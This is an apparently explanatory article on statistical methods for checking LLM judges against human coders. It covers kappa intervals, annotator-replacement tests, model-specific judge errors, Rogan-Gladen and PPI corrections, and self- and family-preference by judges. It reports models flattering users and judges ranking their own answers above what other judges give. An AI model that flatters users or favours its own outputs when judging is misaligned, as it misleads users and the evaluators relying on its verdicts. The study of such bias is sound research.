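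With 50 answers and the same agreement, the standard error would be about 0.12 and the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.97. Halving the standard error requires four times as many answers, and calculating a separate kappa for each model requires a full sample from each.

Dividing by 1 − p_e makes rare categories especially hard to check. In the insult example, raw agreement was again 0.91 on 200 answers, but chance agreement was 0.895. The standard error is therefore about 0.19, and the interval around the kappa of 0.14 is −0.24 to 0.52.

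The formula is rough when a sample contains few cases or kappa is close to 1, so many researchers use a bootstrap instead. With a sample of 200 answers, they draw 200 at random from it, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ashkinaze and colleagues used 2,000 such samples. For the judge and coder B on the random comments, the bootstrap gave 0.39 to 0.86, while the simple formula gives 0.41 to 0.90.

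Both methods account for the choice of answers but not the choice of coders, even though replacing coder A with coder B lowered the judge's kappa from 0.91 to 0.80 on the same 200 comments. They also assume the answers are independent. If models A and B answer the same 100 prompts, one confusing prompt can produce two errors, so it's better to resample whole prompts than single answers.

### One author and 50 items

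Patel and colleagues ran a much smaller check. They disabled selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw on earlier text, and studied how its answers went wrong. An open-weight judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, sorted the failures into loss of coherence, failure to retrieve information, and other. It covered about 7,300 questions, each under two ways of disabling the heads. One author then recoded 50 of the failures without seeing the judge's labels.

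The author and the judge agreed on 39 of the 50 items, giving a kappa of 0.633. Patel and colleagues call this "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but do not report a confidence interval. With chance agreement of 0.40, the simple formula gives a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.82. That range runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the same scale.

The main problem was the "Other" category, which the author and the judge each used six times but agreed on for only two items. The judge may have applied the category badly, or two people might also have disagreed about it. One human coder isn't enough to tell which, so a second coder would have helped more than a narrower interval.

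The way the team chose its sample probably lowered kappa, because "other" made up 12% of the judge's labels in the sample but only about 1% in the full data. Without the ten items that either the judge or the human coder had labelled "other", agreement rises to 37 out of 40 and kappa to 0.851. The higher kappa may be closer to the judge's performance on the distinction that the paper relies on, although leaving out awkward categories often inflates agreement. Patel and colleagues published the full table of counts, so readers can recalculate these figures.

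### Could the judge replace a coder?

Researchers can estimate kappa precisely and still not know whether it is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes/no test of whether the judge agrees with a group of human coders about as well as one of the group's own members does.

At least three people code the same set of answers, usually 50 to 100. The researchers set one coder aside and check, for each answer, whether that coder or the judge matches more of the remaining coders. They then calculate the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as the coder, and the share on which the coder did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.

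A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's share is higher than the coder's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon), which allows for the judge being cheaper. The researchers repeat this with each coder set aside in turn and correct for running several tests. The judge is accepted if it passes the test against at least half of the coders.

A fair comparison between a judge and a human coder scores both against the majority vote of the other coders. Many studies use the majority vote of all the coders, but this favours the humans because each coder's own label counts towards the vote. Individual coders also often disagree with the majority, so a judge's score against it means little without a human score for comparison.

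The choice of margin can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose that on 100 answers the judge and the coder tie on 82, the coder is closer to the group on 14 and the judge is closer on four. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.86 and the coder's is 0.96. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the coders are experts and 0.15 when they are skilled annotators, such as trained students. With a margin of 0.2, the t-statistic is −2.4 and the judge wins. With 0.15, it is −1.2 and the judge loses. If the other coders' results were the same, this judge would pass or fail depending on whether the researchers called their coders experts. With the 0.2 margin, it would pass even though the coder was closer to the group more than three times as often.

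The judge gets a larger margin when it is compared with experts, because experts cost more, so it has the most leeway on tasks that need the most expertise. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models, nearly all passed on every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can reasonably justify, so the test is only convincing if researchers choose the margin before they see the codes.

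The test also assumes that the human coders know the task, because it treats their collective codes as the best available approximation of the truth. If the coders are careless and disagree a lot, a weak judge may pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to always report how much the coders agree with each other.

They tried the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, which was the source of much of the early confidence in model judges.

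Results also varied within datasets. In one, four experts used ten questions to assess the emotional support that language models had offered to queer young people. Every judge passed the question about sensitivity, but on four others no judge passed.

The test also has a prevalence problem, because it doesn't correct for chance. In a dataset of rated summaries, the humans gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The only model to pass on consistency was Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores. Across the whole dataset, its scores correlated only weakly with the humans' scores (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

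### A newer version of the test

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these weaknesses. The test takes three human codes for each answer, replaces one at random with the judge's code, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes across many resamples. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and can be used when different people code different answers. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. The margin therefore depends on how much the humans disagreed, and researchers don't have to classify the coders as experts or students.

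Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). The pass rate was 47% when counting each judge's best prompt, but this figure is somewhat generous because a judge with several attempts on the same data has more chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

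The dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt. On a dataset about loneliness, the human coders' alpha was 0.90, but no judge passed. Replacing one human code with a judge's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. A model may be unable to apply a category even when people clearly agree on how to apply it.

About 100 answers were often enough for a judge to pass the test. But passing means little when the human coders barely agree with each other. In simulations, even a judge that coded at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

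### Are the human labels right?

A more basic objection to all these methods is that human labels are not the truth. Coders can disagree because the category itself is contested, or they can agree and all be wrong. The usual reply is that researchers can measure and report human disagreement, which deals well with contested categories but does almost nothing to address errors that all the coders share.

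When people disagree about a category, checking a judge against separate groups of raters can reveal failures that the pooled result hides. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and the agreement among them was only 0.20. Four judges, using their best prompts, passed the test against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues required a judge to pass separately in each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender or race, only one of the four did. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

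Disagreement can also come from one coder's threshold. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) report in *Anecdoctoring* that one very cautious coder lowered agreement to 0.650, whereas a slightly different cut-off gave 0.985.

When comparing models A and B, researchers can report the coders' disagreement and also calculate each model's flattery rate separately from each coder's labels. If A flatters more than B by both the strict and the lenient coder's labels, the disagreement over the threshold doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking changes, it depends on which coder's definition of flattery is used, which a majority vote would have concealed.

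Mistakes that the judge shares with the human coders are harder to deal with, because they look like agreement. Suppose both coders believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When a model goes along with a user who claims this, they will think the answer is correct and code it as "no" for flattery. A judge that learned the same myth from its training data will do the same. All three will agree, every kappa will rise, and the study will undercount flattery. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with the humans, and kappa can't detect them either.

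Finding such errors requires information from outside the coding. Omar and colleagues had this for one dataset of photographs with known labels, which a typical human coder labelled correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when the humans are mostly right. The result may not apply to recognising flattery, which is much more open to dispute than naming the object in a photograph.

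In the flattery study, the codebook could state the correct fact beside each false belief, so that neither the coders nor the judge had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers could also write a few answers themselves, some accepting the false belief and some correcting it, and mix them in with the real ones. If the coders and the judge misjudge the same planted answers, their agreement elsewhere deserves less trust. Planted answers can't settle whether a compliment is excessive, because that depends on how the codebook defines "excessive", so researchers should publish the codebook along with the rates.

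## How judge errors turn into apparent differences between models

To test the third premise, that the judge's errors fall alike on every company's answers, researchers have to split the table of 200 flattery codes by model. Suppose that the human labels are sound, that the checked answers are a random sample, and that the split looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and judge both say yes | 18 | 18 |
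| Only the humans say yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the judge says yes | 4 | 10 |
| Both say no | 76 | 70 |
| Flattery rate by the human codes | 20% | 20% |
| Flattery rate by the judge's codes | 22% | 28% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.67 |

In this version of the example, the two models flatter equally often according to the human coders, but the judge codes more of B's answers as flattery. The judge missed two cases from each model, so the whole gap comes from its false alarms, four on A's answers and ten on B's. The pooled kappa is still 0.74, and even the kappa for B's answers alone, 0.67, counts as "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

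Coding more answers with the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem. If the judge's rates on all 2,000 answers from each model are also 22% and 28%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 9 points. That interval allows only for sampling error, so a larger study would narrow it around six points even though the true gap is zero.

### The error equation

The judge's yes codes come from two sources, the true cases it recognises and the non-cases it wrongly flags. This gives

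measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The measured rate is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22 for A and 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.28 for B.

If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is 0.81 for the pooled answers. Equal error rates therefore shrink a real difference, but they can't create or reverse a difference as long as the judge does better than chance.

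Medical tests make errors too, and epidemiologists call these errors non-differential misclassification when they are equally likely in both groups. According to *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), such errors usually bias a result towards no effect. Researchers can find this reassuring, since a difference that still appears despite the errors is probably real and larger than it looks.

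That reasoning fails when the error is differential, that is, when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for A and B are the same as in the human check, and only the true flattery rates change.

| True rate, A | True rate, B | Judge's rate, A | Judge's rate, B | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 22% | 28% | Creates one |
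| 20% | 25% | 22% | 32% | Doubles it |
| 27% | 20% | 28% | 28% | Hides it |
| 25% | 20% | 26% | 28% | Reverses it |

The direction of the bias depends on which errors are more common in which group. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a test that found 97.5% of cases in one group and 92.5% in the other. When the test gave no false alarms, higher sensitivity in vaccinated people made the vaccine look less effective than it was, and higher sensitivity in unvaccinated people made it look more effective. When the test also gave false alarms for 1% of non-cases, the vaccine always looked less effective than it was.

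False alarms have so much influence because most people in such a study do not have the condition, just as most answers in the flattery study are not flattering. When 20% of answers are flattering, a ten-point drop in the judge's sensitivity lowers the measured rate by two points, while a ten-point drop in specificity raises it by eight.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, restates the equation using only counts. For each group, the calculation subtracts the judge's misses from its false alarms and divides by the number of answers. This gives +2 points for A and +8 for B. The six-point difference is exactly the error in the measured gap.

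The size of the false gap therefore depends on the kind of errors as well as their number. Suppose the judge had still made 12 errors on B's answers, but six were false alarms and six were misses. B's kappa would fall from 0.67 to 0.63, yet its measured rate would be correct and the false gap would shrink from six points to two. Separate kappas for each model are better than a pooled one, but a lower kappa doesn't always mean a less accurate rate.

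### Differential error in real data

Crayton checked whether an automatic scorer's error rates differed between prompts. The same mathematics applies to comparisons between companies. Six models answered 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt. The scorer coded whether each answer made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, using fixed rules for most answers and a DeepSeek model for ambiguous ones. On a balanced check of 288 answers, it reached an F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of yes codes that are correct. But the scorer's false-positive rate was 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another.

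Those two percentages come from one false alarm among 38 non-cases and seven among 21. A test across all six prompts could not rule out equal rates (p = 0.105).

Crayton's second check, which was more informative, used 300 matched sets, each containing one model's answers to the same question under several prompts. The scorer's codes showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. The reference rater's codes showed an increase of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of codes. The reference rater was also a language model, Mistral Large 3, so its codes may be wrong too, although a second model from another company also gave 2.3 points.

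A smaller study did compare its judge with a human. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) examined how well language models improve the readable code that a decompiler produces from a finished program. The judge ranked the versions much as a human rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But the gap between the raw and improved code was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores than in the human's, and nearly all of the disagreement was about the raw code. The figure of 2.8 is uncertain because one person rated only 20 pairs. Still, the judge's gap was larger in 17 of them, so a few odd scores are unlikely to explain the difference. If the human was right, the judge was too harsh on the raw code and therefore exaggerated the benefit of improving it.

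### How many answers to check for each model

The flattery check is too small to show that the judge treats A and B differently. Its false-positive rates of 5% and 12.5% come from 80 non-cases per model. The 7.5-point difference has a 95% interval from about −1 to 16. Even if the true rates were 5% and 12.5%, a check of this size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two false-positive rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

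non-cases per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 5% and 12.5%, this comes to about 220 non-cases per model. Since a fifth of the answers are cases, the humans would have to code about 275 answers from each model instead of 100. Crayton's planning figure is similar, at 292 non-cases per prompt to detect a ten-point difference between rates of around 20% to 30%.

Sensitivity is harder to compare because the check contains only 20 cases per model. Researchers would need about 200 cases per model, or nearly 1,000 randomly chosen answers, to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. At a true rate of 20%, though, that difference would shift the measured gap by only two points. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore worry about false alarms first.

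A check of 50 or 100 answers per model that finds no significant difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that the rates are equal. Having humans code both models' answers to the same prompts is also worthwhile, because researchers can then directly compare the gap between the models in the human codes with the gap in the judge's codes, as Crayton did, without first estimating every error rate.

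### Correcting the measured rates

Researchers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the error equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

J is the denominator. Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

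In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given correct negative results to 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results could be false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the test's specificity was measured on only 32 people. A study of a rare behaviour, such as the insults that occur in 3% of answers, would have the same difficulty.

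For a comparison between groups, Edwards and colleagues apply the correction within each group, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity. They reserve a single set of error rates for cases where researchers can assume that the errors are non-differential. A single set is tempting because it requires fewer human labels. In the flattery study, the choice decides the result:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
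|---|---|---|---|
| Human codes | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Judge's codes, uncorrected | 22% | 28% | 6 points |
| One correction shared by both models | 16% | 24% | 7 points |
| A separate correction for each model | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The shared correction widens the false gap. The specificity terms cancel when researchers subtract one corrected rate from the other, so the correction only divides the gap by J, which increases it from 6 to 7.4 (6 / 0.81). A shared correction therefore cannot change which model has the higher rate, provided J is positive.

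### When one correction can serve several models

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Rogan-Gladen correction to model judges and worked out when researchers can reuse it. The judge's sensitivity (how often it codes a true case correctly) and specificity (how often it codes a non-case correctly) must be the same on the answers that humans labelled and the answers that need correcting. The true rate may differ between the two sets.

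For one correction to cover both A and B, this condition requires the judge to have equal sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers. This is the third premise again, so a shared correction assumes what researchers need to check. Lee and colleagues consider the condition realistic because the same judge codes both sets with the same prompt. They acknowledge that it can fail if the judge also reacts to the length or style of an answer, and they suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. Models from different companies often differ in both length and style, so grouping answers by company is an obvious place to start.

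Lee and colleagues' results show how model-specific errors can distort a ranking. They ranked six models by win rate on Chatbot Arena, comparing the judge's verdicts with human votes. Over 100 random splits of the data, the ranking from Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never matched the human ranking, while the ranking from the corrected win rates matched it in 37. Applying the same correction to every model couldn't have changed the order, so the improvement must come from error rates that differ between models.

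With GPT-4.1 as judge, the correction reduced the number of splits that matched the human ranking from 86 to 46. The error rates were estimated from a tenth of the data, and the noise in those estimates outweighed the bias the correction removed. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the data to estimate the error rates, the correction helped again, raising the number of matching splits from 61 to 75.

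### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate on the unchecked answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeds the humans' on the checked ones. For A that is 22 − 2 = 20%, and for B it is 28 − 8 = 20%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method never treats the predictions, here the judge's codes, as the truth. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

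Plain PPI can be less precise than the human codes alone if the judge is bad enough. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this with a weight, λ (lambda), on the judge's contribution:

estimate = human rate on checked answers + λ × (judge's rate on unchecked answers − judge's rate on checked answers)

Suppose the judge codes 25% of A's 1,900 unchecked answers as flattery, compared with 22% of the 100 checked ones. The checked answers probably contained slightly less flattery than the rest. Plain PPI, in which λ is 1, adds the full three-point difference to the human rate of 20% and gives 23%. With λ at 0, the estimate is just the human rate. PPI++ sets λ from the data to minimise the estimate's uncertainty, and for A the best value is about 0.75, which gives 22%. λ gets closer to 0 as the correlation between the judge's codes and the human codes weakens.

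PPI and PPI++ both require the checked answers to come from the same population as the unchecked ones, so they must be sampled at random from each model's own answers. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on data where 50% of answers were truly positive. If only 25% of the checked answers are positive, plain PPI gives an estimate of 40% with this judge, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 50%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same advantage for Rogan-Gladen in a test with GPT-4o-mini as judge. When the labelled and test data had different shares of positive answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were within 0.007 of the truth on average, while the paper's own method, which uses continuous scores, was off by up to 0.14.

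An enriched sample like the one in *The As-If Machine* would therefore bias PPI unless the researchers weighted the answers. It could also bias the Rogan-Gladen correction, because selecting comments by the judge's labels inflated the judge's apparent sensitivity.

### The price of a separate correction

Correcting each model separately removes the false gap from the flattery example but leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 100 checked and 1,900 unchecked answers per model, the 95% margin of error on the gap between A and B is about 11 points from the human codes alone. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections reduce this to about 10 points, and PPI++ reduces it to about 7.5. The extra judge codes therefore reduce the margin by a third at best. For B alone, the Rogan-Gladen rate is slightly less precise than the rate from its 100 human codes.

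With 400 human-coded answers per model, the margin of error under PPI++ would be about four points, so a real gap of six points would usually be detectable. A study of seven models would need 2,800 human codes.

Lee and colleagues calculated how good a judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human coding alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited free judge codes. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they assessed this way was good enough on Chatbot Arena votes, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

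Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on more recent Chatbot Arena votes in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. A simple interval from the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges' verdicts added essentially no precision.

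The reason is that they were poor at predicting these votes. GPT-4o-mini's J was 0.43 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 for Qwen3-235B. Chen and colleagues take this variation as a reason to correct the results. Some of the variation may be due to chance, because each figure is based on so few votes.

### Biology: a confident lead for the weaker model

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested shared and separate corrections on data where the true difference between models was known from an answer key. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, including 717 in biology and 1,290 in mathematics. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

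A third of the questions were used to estimate the judges' error rates, and the rest were used to compare the models. The shared correction estimated error rates from Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models, as a team might do if it had labels for an older model and wanted to add a new one without paying for more labels. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, so a negative number means Qwen appears better.

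| | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma judge | Mathematics, Mistral judge | Mathematics, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.115 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | −0.330 | −0.218 | −0.089 | −0.057 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | −0.002 | −0.066 | −0.037 | −0.008 |
| PPI++ | +0.149 | +0.137 | −0.009 | −0.008 |

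In biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and its raw codes put Qwen almost 13 points ahead. The shared correction divided this false lead by Qwen's J of 0.38, which increased it to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Gemma 4 31B made the same kind of mistake, although it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3.

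Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided a confident wrong answer, but only because their intervals were too wide to be informative. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated Gemma 3's lead by a factor of about three, and its intervals mostly excluded the true value. This is probably because PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight and so relies mainly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3 may by chance have had a larger lead. The PPI++ estimate was nearly the same with either judge, which fits this explanation.

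The mathematics results look less dramatic, but they are closer to the situation in many comparisons. The two models were nearly tied, and the judges were much better than in biology. Yet with either judge, both the uncorrected codes and the shared correction gave Qwen a lead whose interval excluded zero. PPI++ gave estimates near zero, with intervals that contained the true difference.

Fiedler also derives the size of the mistake. If researchers correct A's rate with error rates from B's answers, then

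bias in A's rate = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J for B

where each difference is A's value minus B's. In the flattery study, the sensitivities are equal and the specificities differ by 0.075, so the bias is −0.8 × 0.075 / 0.775, or about −8 points. A's corrected rate would be 12% instead of 20%. In mathematics with Mistral Large, the formula accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the shared correction underestimated Gemma 3.

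Fiedler's data differ from a typical coding study in ways that affect how far the numbers carry over. The judges assessed whether answers were correct, not how a model behaved, and an answer key replaced human coders. The compared models were small and old by the standards of late 2026. The judges were also much weaker than the one in the flattery example. With that judge's J of 0.81, a shared correction would inflate a false gap by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2.6 for Mistral Large in biology. A better judge makes a shared correction less harmful, but the correction still can't remove differential error.

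### J and ΔJ as warning signs

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each compared model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ (delta J), with confidence intervals for both. Any correction will be unstable if J is low, and applying the same correction to both models is indefensible if ΔJ is far from zero.

These figures gave a clear warning in biology, where J with Mistral Large was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ (−0.456 to −0.125) excluded zero. They gave almost no warning in mathematics, where J was 0.40 and 0.52 with Mistral Large, and 0.64 and 0.67 with the Gemma judge. Both intervals for ΔJ in mathematics included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead. Fiedler therefore regards an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for a shared correction.

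ΔJ can also miss errors that make two models look different, because J adds sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on A's answers, and a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% on B's. J is 0.85 for both, so ΔJ is zero. But if both models flatter in 20% of their answers, the judge will flag 22% of A's answers and 27% of B's.

Something similar happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Its sensitivity differed slightly in the opposite direction, so the interval for ΔJ included zero. Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen was 0.012, but the estimate was 0.093 with the uncorrected codes and 0.208 with the shared correction.

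A judge can also make large errors and still produce a plausible gap between models. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw codes gave Gemma 3 a lead of 0.025, almost exactly the true 0.026. But they put both models' accuracy at around 70%, when it was just over 30%. The close match in the gap was luck, because with J below 0.2 for both models, equal error rates would have shrunk the gap to less than 0.01.

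Sensitivity and specificity for each model, with their intervals, are more useful than ΔJ alone. If researchers publish the four counts for every compared model, as in the table for A and B, readers can calculate all of these and apply either correction.

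## Do judges favour their own model or its relatives?

In the flattery example, the judge wrongly flagged 5% of A's non-flattering answers and 12.5% of B's. One possible reason is that the judge and model A come from the same company. Because flattery is a fault, a judge that favoured A would flag fewer of A's answers. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality explains, and family preference when it does the same for answers from its developer's other models.

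Most research on this question is about judges that rate the quality of answers. A judge may give its own model or a relative high scores because the answers are good, so researchers first have to separate favouritism from merit.

### When the judge's own answer is the best one

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care. Each then acted as a judge and ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were shown in random order, without the models' names. The study collected 13,760 judgments, including those from a second set of tasks and some extra conditions.

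Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. That alone doesn't show bias, because a judge's win rate for its own answers partly depends on how good they are, and the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers best on average.

Ansari and colleagues separate the two by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge:

answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

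Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means a model placed its own answer closer to the top than the other judges did. All the ranks compared are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because its answer is good.

The table's two columns of average ranks are calculated from the published win rates and biases. The last column shows the same fixed-answer comparison using the 0-to-5 scores the judges gave alongside their rankings.

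| Judge | Its rank for its own answers | Other judges' rank for them | Answer rank bias | Own-answer win rate | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
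| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

On average, the models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). This bias would not have shown up in win rates for the two Qwen models, which ranked their own answers near the bottom but higher than the other judges did. The biases aren't fully comparable between judges, because the others already placed Opus's answers at 2.0. Opus could therefore raise its own answers by only about one position, and it raised them by nearly that much.

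The outside judges are language models too, and physicians had not finished checking the answers. If the physicians ranked Sol's answers as highly as Sol did, its 2.94 would reflect good judgement rather than bias. But whatever the physicians conclude, the eight models overrated themselves by about 1.1 positions on average, because the ranks in a list of eight average 4.5 and the ranks the models gave their own answers average 3.4.

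Hiding the models' names made almost no difference to the bias. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The scoring criteria did not cause the bias either, since it was 1.26 positions on 100 questions that the judges ranked without criteria. The bias was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the same models ranked 200 simulated consultations with patients.

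### Answers from the same family

Researchers can avoid self-preference by never letting a judge code its own answers, but the judge might still favour related models. For example, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* used GPT-4.1 to judge GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are also OpenAI models.

In Ansari and colleagues' data, judges placed the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it can't isolate family preference. But combined with a bias of about 1.4 positions for judges' own answers, it implies a bias of about 1.2 for their relative's answers. If judges had favoured only their own answers, including the relative's answer would have roughly halved the bias, to about 0.6. The estimate is rough and has no confidence interval, but it suggests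 that replacing a judge with another model from its family would remove little of the bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested family preference more directly, since no judge saw its own answers. The study used four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments in total. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, the pair counted as a tie.

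### Rows and columns

These results fill a grid with one row for each judge and one column for each family of answers. Each cell holds the average support that a judge gave a family, which Awuni and colleagues break down as follows:

support = 0.5 + quality of the answers' family + affinity between judge and family

Quality and affinity are deviations from the average, so each sums to zero across the four families. Affinity also sums to zero across the four judges. The equation needs no term for lenient judges, because a judge divides exactly one point of support in every comparison.

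The natural way to look for bias is along a row, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. Since the qualities sum to zero, the other three families' average quality is minus one third of this family's. Affinity works the same way, which gives

row difference = 4/3 × (quality + affinity)

A judge from a strong family will therefore look biased even if it is fair. Going down a column instead compares the support that one family's answers get from their own family's judge with the support they get from the other three judges. The quality of those answers is the same in every cell, so it cancels:

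column difference = 4/3 × affinity

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Column difference | Row difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

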